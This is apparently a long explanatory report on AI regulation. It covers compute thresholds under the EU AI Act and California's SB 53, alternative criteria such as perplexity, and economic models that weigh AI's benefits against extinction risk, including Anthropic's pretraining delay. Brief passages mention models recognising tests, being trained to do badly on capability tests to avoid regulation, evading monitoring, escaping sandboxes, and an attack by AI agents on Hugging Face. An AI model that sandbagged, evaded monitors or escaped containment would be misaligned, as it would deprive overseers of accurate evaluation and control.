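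*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for using training computation to decide which models a law covers. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders can check it, because the company that rents out the chips knows roughly how long a customer used them, even if it never sees the model. And large training runs are expensive, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

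### The arithmetic

For most language models, a simple approximation is enough:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the training computation in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

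6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is above the EU's line and below California's. The table adds Olmo 3, counting only its main pretraining stage, and a larger invented model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Example above | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
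| Larger example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* is the number used per token. Developers can also calculate the total number of operations from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each chip ran, its top speed in operations per second and the share of that speed it achieved.

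The second method gives a rough idea of cost. A common chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If it runs at half that speed and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $11 million and 10²⁶ about $112 million, not counting staff, experiments and failed runs.

### Europe's two lines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for counting as a general-purpose model at all. It applies to models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft proposed 10²², according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were research models from non-commercial groups, which the law wasn't meant to cover.

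This lower threshold is only a guide. Narrow models such as speech transcribers aren't covered even if they exceed it, and an unusually versatile model that falls below it can still be covered.

The 10²⁵ threshold is a presumption too. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is too weak to qualify, but not that its safeguards make a capable model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

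Developers have to count pretraining, later training and the computation used to generate private training data, including data they threw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that they distilled into a smaller one. Their estimates only need to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could be just over the threshold.

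*Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The modification must take more than a third of the computation used for the original or, if the company can't find out that figure, more than a third of the relevant legal threshold. Hardly any ordinary customer will become a provider this way. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, a third is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the telephone company trained that model further on 100 million tokens of old complaints, it would use about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of that amount.

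### California's single line

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining would exceed the threshold after another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

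Unlike the EU's threshold, this one is the definition itself, so a developer can't argue that a model above it should be exempt, and no official can add a capable model that falls below it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### What Anthropic disclosed

This definition was tested in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

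Those models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are, so the law's duties to publish a report before release and to report critical incidents would not apply to them.

Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because "most" allows exceptions and one model above 10²⁶ is enough to make a company a frontier developer. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than that without contradicting the statement.

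The EU's rules may still cover these models. Any that took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train fall within the presumption. Kaplan gave no lower limit, so some could be below 10²⁵, but the Commission could still classify a model as covered if it matches the most advanced ones.

The disclosure also provides little information about other companies. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra. The top seven models on its list all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no figure. Outsiders had overestimated the totals for Claude, so these estimates may be wrong too.

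Anthropic concludes that California's threshold is too high. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, although this would probably affect Anthropic more than most competitors. McCandlish also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. If he is right, the attack is a strong example, but Anthropic competes with the company whose agents carried it out.

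### Why a fixed line drifts

Better algorithms are the main reason a model can be at the frontier with so little computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The computation needed would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

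Small developers may not benefit that quickly. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, the same technique might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. The leading companies' savings are therefore a poor guide to what a start-up can do with a thousandth of their computation.

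Distillation is another way to get more ability from less counted computation. Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A trillion of those tokens are private answers from a larger model with a trillion parameters. Generating them takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since each token needs about two operations per parameter. The EU total is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold for the presumption, even if the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

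Neither law counts the computation a model uses while answering. A user can pay for a longer chain of reasoning, or for 50 attempts at an exploit instead of one. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of working, making 50 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 92%, but the total computation used in training stays the same.

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, and it still misses some efficient frontier models.

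How to correct this depends on the threshold's purpose. Lawmakers have to raise it as training runs grow if they want to find the most advanced models, but lower it as algorithms improve if they want to catch every model that could help someone make a virus. Erben and colleagues recommend the first purpose, with a threshold that picks out the top 10 to 20 models, because tracking a fixed level of ability gets harder every year. That fits the EU's definition, which changes as the most advanced models improve. It fits California's less well, because under that definition 50 deaths are a catastrophe whether or not the model that contributed to them was among the most advanced.

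### Other ways to choose

| Criterion | When a developer knows the result | What it can miss | Cost of applying it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | before training | efficient models | low | distil from a larger model |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | mostly after training | dangers nobody has thought to test | high | test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly |
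| Number of users | after release | models with few users or only internal ones | low | spread users over several products |
| Revenue or research spending | every year | capable models from small companies | low | move work to a partner |
| Perplexity | after pretraining | gains from later training | low | make the model bad at predicting some texts |

Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps with and without the model. But the laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks and still could not establish whether a model was useful. The draft EU guidelines called capability benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, and Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability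 evaluations were "not on track" for the role governance plans give them. Evaluation has since become harder because models can recognise tests.

The number of users is a better measure of how much harm a shared fault could do. The AI Act already lists it among the criteria for designating a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users would be a bad criterion for the risk of misuse, because a dangerous model can have few users, as Claude Mythos Preview did at first.

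Thresholds based on spending or revenue don't become outdated when algorithms improve, and accountants already check the figures. SB 53 uses revenue as a second test, applying its heavier duties only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with a highly capable model but no sales would be exempt from those duties.

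This kind of test also bears on the main objection to a lower threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that a threshold there would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). The ratio is about right for GPT-6 Astra but wrong for most of this year's Claude models, which took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and possibly less than 10²⁵. Sacks has a point about cost, though, because many start-ups can raise $11 million for a training run but few of them could pay for a large safety department.

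A law can protect smaller developers by covering only large companies that have trained large models. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

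### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well they predict text, instead of by how much computation went into them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal is for pacing development, but a law could also use perplexity to decide which models it covers.

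Perplexity is another way to express the loss that training reduces:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a new algorithm predicts equally well with 90% fewer FLOPs, perplexity stays the same. The relationship between perplexity and capability therefore drifts much less as algorithms improve, and Kaplan calls loss a far better measure of capability than total training computation.

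Kaplan still has three objections to using loss as a limit, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*. The objections are that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that a developer can make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

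There is good evidence for the first objection. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A perplexity threshold would have classed the models in each group as equally capable, whereas a FLOP count at least includes the compute used for reinforcement learning.

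Loss can also fall faster without a matching speed-up in capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that capability scores did not speed up to match, and researchers don't agree on why.

A model that never writes the letter Z illustrates the second objection. It can be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They expect subtler tricks, so they want auditors to read the training code and data. They also worry that companies would keep inventing better algorithms while the limit held, then improve their models very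 quickly once it was lifted. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and the companies could amend it.

Losses per token are hard to compare across companies because their models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this effect would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Measuring the loss per character on a shared text would solve the problem.

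### Computation as a first filter

Defenders of computing thresholds mostly accept that the measure is crude, but argue that it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Suppose 1,000 new models appear in a year, 20 of them need thorough safety tests, and testing one costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If the 40 models with the most training computation include 18 of the 20, testing only those 40 costs $40 million and misses two that need tests.

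That is more acceptable in the EU, where the Commission can still designate the two models, than in California, where they stay outside the definition until the legislature changes it. California's threshold therefore has to be low enough to miss very few models, and Kaplan's figures suggest that it isn't. Lowering it to 10²⁵ while keeping the revenue test would cover more of the efficient models without burdening most start-ups.

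The models a filter selects also need to be properly tested. Anthropic proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and judge finished models by their capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. None of these criteria has a threshold as simple as 10²⁵, and the last two matter even before a model has any outside customers.

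## How can the gains be weighed against a chance of catastrophe?

Even after thorough testing, somebody has to decide whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk. For ordinary dangers, economists start from the choices people already make. For example, some workers take dangerous jobs for higher pay, and the extra pay shows roughly how much they want in return for a small added chance of dying. A few economists and philosophers have applied similar reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone.

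### Jones's model

The best-known calculation is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by an economist at Stanford. In the paper's model, advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses *T*, the number of years to run the AI. After *T* years, growth and risk both stop, and if humanity has survived, people keep their higher consumption forever.

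After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). Let *u*(*c*) be a person's utility, or well-being, from consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. Society then wants to maximise

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Running the AI a little longer costs utility at the rate δ*u*(*c*), because everyone might die, and adds utility at the rate *g* × *u*′(*c*) × *c*, because the survivors are richer. (*u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption.) At the best stopping point the two are equal, which gives

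*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, it is about 6, since economists usually value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000 a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra goods become worth less. Society should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/δ years of consumption.

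Suppose *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, so that *g*/δ is 10. How long it takes the value of life to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Setting *c*₀ to 1, two standard assumptions give very different answers:

- With logarithmic utility, *u* = 6 + ln *c*, and the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means 55 times today's consumption. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
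- With a risk aversion of 2, *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. This takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

If δ is 2% instead, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all, whichever assumption is right. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls the two values of δ "completely made up". Growth of 10% would be five times the American average of the past 150 years.

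### Why the answers differ so much

With logarithmic utility, people's well-being can rise without limit. With a risk aversion of 2, it starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better, while extinction would take away everything. The table shows expected utility when δ is 1%.

| Years of running the AI | Chance of survival | Expected utility, logarithmic | Expected utility, risk aversion 2 |
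|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 96% | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 90% | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 82% | 6.55 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 67% | 6.70 | 4.68 |

In the last column, the best choice is only 1.4% better than never running the AI, while running it for 40 years is 22% worse than never running it. A society unsure which column describes it loses less by being careful. Stopping at 4.5 years when 40 would have been best lowers expected utility by about 8%, while running the AI for 40 years when 4.5 would have been best lowers it by 23%.

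Economists often use a risk aversion above 1. Jones also finds the logarithmic case unappealing because it implies that people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty if AI could deliver infinite consumption at once.

### What longer lives do to the answer

A second version of the model has a single risk, which comes at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Future well-being also counts for 1% less with each year of delay, after allowing for births. With a risk aversion of 2, total utility is

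7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*)

where *r* is the death rate plus that 1%. Without AI this comes to 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10% growth it rises to about 342, so AI is worth adopting if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, total utility rises to 458, and the acceptable risk jumps to 29%.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
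|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In this model, extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra goods do, so medical progress matters far more to a cautious society than wealth, even infinite wealth. But halving the death rate at every age would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, which is an enormous assumption.

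The calculation also offers only two options, adopting the AI now or never. If narrower or safer systems could produce the same treatments, those treatments would not be a reason to accept the larger risk. If society could wait 20 years for a safer version, it could still get most of the gain. In a post also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Houlden extends the model to allow pauses. An error in the original code hid some cases in which a pause was best, but the corrected version includes them.

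### Adopting slowly while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. Waiting is valuable when the damage would be hard to reverse. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 100 − 100 = 0. If one year of study would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting, then adopting it only if it is safe, has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81.

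In the multi-sector model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the best adoption path is gradual and convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up. Faster growth can make the best path slower if the damage from misuse is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a better technology can then also do more harm. The paper's later version adds that the damage must also be large, and says that the best path is "typically" convex.

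In this model, companies adopt the technology too fast if other people bear part of the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough, because it slows harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A government that regulated each sector separately might let a telephone company use a new foundation model to sort complaints long before it let an electricity company use one to run the grid.

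Gradual adoption does less to reduce risks that arise during training and testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face. To learn about such risks gradually, a developer would have to limit what its own models can access and how quickly it makes them more capable.

### The cost of delay to people alive now

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

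It assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. These are the points at which average life expectancy is the same either way. Most people would not call a 97% chance of death acceptable, and Bostrom notes that few would even bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

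The more realistic question is how long to wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *p* the current risk of catastrophe, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than people die. Without discounting, the best moment to launch is when *p* has fallen to

(*m* − 1/1,400) / (*m* + *k*)

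which gives these waiting times:

| How much the risk falls each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. Discounting the future generally lengthens the wait, as does valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. A better quality of life after launch shortens the wait.

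The 2.5% annual death rate in this calculation is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. With that rate, the 2.6-year wait in the table becomes 4.4 years. For long delays, 0.75% would be too low, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the finished system to study, so he often favours moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment. The pause should be longer if the system fails tests. This is sensible if the tests are informative, but METR and others doubt that current tests would reveal serious misalignment.

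If medicine slowed ageing before superintelligence arrived, people could also reasonably wait longer for a much safer launch. If they knew that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to about as much risk of dying as 9.5 years does today.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" and considers it an argument for rushing (Häggström, *Full speed ahead*). A critic in the paper's online discussion expects people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration, whatever its caveats. Bostrom replies there that the person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible ethical position, not an overall verdict. The introduction to the forum version also warns readers not to fixate on the numbers.

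### What the calculations leave out

Nobody knows δ, the chance that AI causes extinction. Estimates run from well under 1% to more than 10%. The 4.9% cutoff in Jones's second model falls within that range, so the formula can't settle the dispute between people with different estimates.

Averaging the risk estimates can hide the value of finding out more. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 4%. The average is 2.05%, so in Jones's first model society should not start running the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, if society first learned that the true risk was 0.1%, it should run the AI for about 27 years. Research that distinguishes the two cases could therefore be worth more than either starting now or giving up.

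In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and on how governments regulate them. He rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice", in which the odds are fixed. His argument is a good reason to compare particular ways of building AI with one another, as well as with abandoning it, but it does not show that any company's precautions are good enough.

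Counting future generations can change the result even more than δ does. If AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million more deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If another 100 billion people would be born later and count equally, a cut of 0.06 points would be enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if the future is not discounted, a future without extinction has infinite value, so no finite gain could justify losing it. With discounting, early gains can outweigh even a certain extinction later.

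In Jones's calculations, caring more about future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk. Assuming infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations live longer too. The increase depends heavily on the assumption that the choice is now or never. If people could gain longer lives a few decades later at less risk, nearly all of those generations would benefit anyway and would have a much better chance of existing.

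Jones also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people consider extinction worse, since it also ends families, cultures and everything that later generations might have done. Giving extinction extra weight would lower all the cutoffs.

The gains would also be distributed differently from the risks. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and should accept only about 0.8%. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch. But the owners of AI companies may receive a large share of the gains,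 while poor people bear the same risk of extinction with no guarantee of higher incomes or access to new treatments.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Democracies do impose some risks on people who object, such as those from traffic and power stations, but people can challenge these decisions through laws, courts and elections. A private company that trains a model has no democratic mandate to impose such a risk, even if it has weighed the risk correctly. Future people cannot consent either to launching the model or to holding it back.

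### Precaution and fixed limits

The precautionary principle is a way to decide without a reliable estimate of δ. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes it as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm, and presents it as the reasoning behind a March 2023 open letter. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no discernible pause followed.

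Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model and profits from releasing it. Its weakness is that delay can also do irreparable harm, for example to a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. A strict version would therefore forbid both releasing a model and delaying it. A milder version, which delays a risky step while there is something useful to learn, is much like the policy Acemoglu and Lensman derive by weighing costs and benefits.

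Engineers in some industries instead work with fixed limits on risk, which apply however large the promised benefits are. Aviation authorities expect manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner has a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. In the United States, a common benchmark for severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core is a probability of one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

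With 10% growth, a risk aversion of 2 and a true extinction risk from AI of 0.5% a year, the best choice under Jones's formula is to run the AI for 11 years, with a total chance of extinction of about 5%. A limit of one in 10,000 a year would rule out running it at all. The two methods give the same answer only if the risk is above 1.7% a year, where both rule out running the AI, or below 0.01%, where both allow it. The 1% a year in Jones's main example falls in the wide range between. One in 10,000 would also be a generous limit for extinction, since it is the limit used for reactor core damage, a far smaller disaster.

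Numerical risk limits work in aviation and nuclear power because engineers can test components, analyse how failures combine and learn from past accidents. Nobody can use these methods to calculate the probability that a new model will escape control. Developers cannot yet honestly prove that the risk is below one in 10,000, so a strict numerical limit would for now amount to a ban on the most advanced models. Some people would welcome a ban. An alternative is to limit things that evaluators can measure, such as how often an agent gets out of a sandbox, but the link between those measurements and catastrophe is uncertain.

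### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The two main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), are to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

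The delay to dangerous capabilities is probably much shorter. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates a median delay of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), which it considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can improve their methods with existing models and use the results when training begins.

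By a rough calculation, the delay could be worthwhile even for people alive today. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent all deaths, an assumption that favors the case against the delay, and that this now happens two and a half days later. About 425,000 more people would die. That is about one in 20,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least that much. If the benefits arrive a full six weeks later, it has to lower the chance by about one in 1,200. Jones's formula, which weighs lost growth instead of lost lives, gives a threshold of about one in 9,000 for two and a half days.

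To justify the delay, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% need only believe that the extra work removes about one two-thousandth of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, would need to believe that the work removes a little over 1% of it. The delay therefore looks reasonable across a wide range of views about AI, provided Anthropic uses the time well and nothing else makes the risk worse.

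The second condition is harder to judge. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause could therefore let a less careful competitor get ahead. Bostrom lists other ways pauses can backfire. Work can move to secret or military programmes, or researchers can keep improving algorithms during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ends. A pause of two or three days leaves little time for such improvements to build up, but it also gives governments and other companies almost no time to prepare.

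Precaution favours delaying until the safeguards are ready, which is close to what Anthropic has promised. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. A fixed limit on risk, such as one in 10,000, gives no clear answer because the company's published rating for misalignment is "low" rather than a probability.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. A waiting period is closer to Bostrom's suggestion of pausing once the system exists, and it directly targets the use of models to build better ones. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sets of estimates use versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they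 are not independent.

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays can exceed a single waiting period because the company waits again after each new model. But they stay short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

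Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and would prefer to pause AI research and development while countries negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day period to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near a cliff. Lifland and Häggström could accept that the delay does more good than harm and still consider it far too short.

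### Public opinion on the pace

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% held this view, 8% said AI was developing too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, too small to affect the overall majority.

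The wording of a survey question can change the results a lot. In a recent Pew survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, but 37% chose a middle answer that some other surveys do not offer. Roser compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in every one.

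People can expect large benefits from AI and still worry about it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports both attitudes, and finds that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. A poll about the pace of AI development cannot supply the missing numbers in Jones's formula, because people who answer "too fast" may fear losing a job or may fear extinction, and the question does not mention what they would give up if progress slowed. The poll is still relevant to consent, because companies that speed up development cannot claim that the public has asked them to take the risk.
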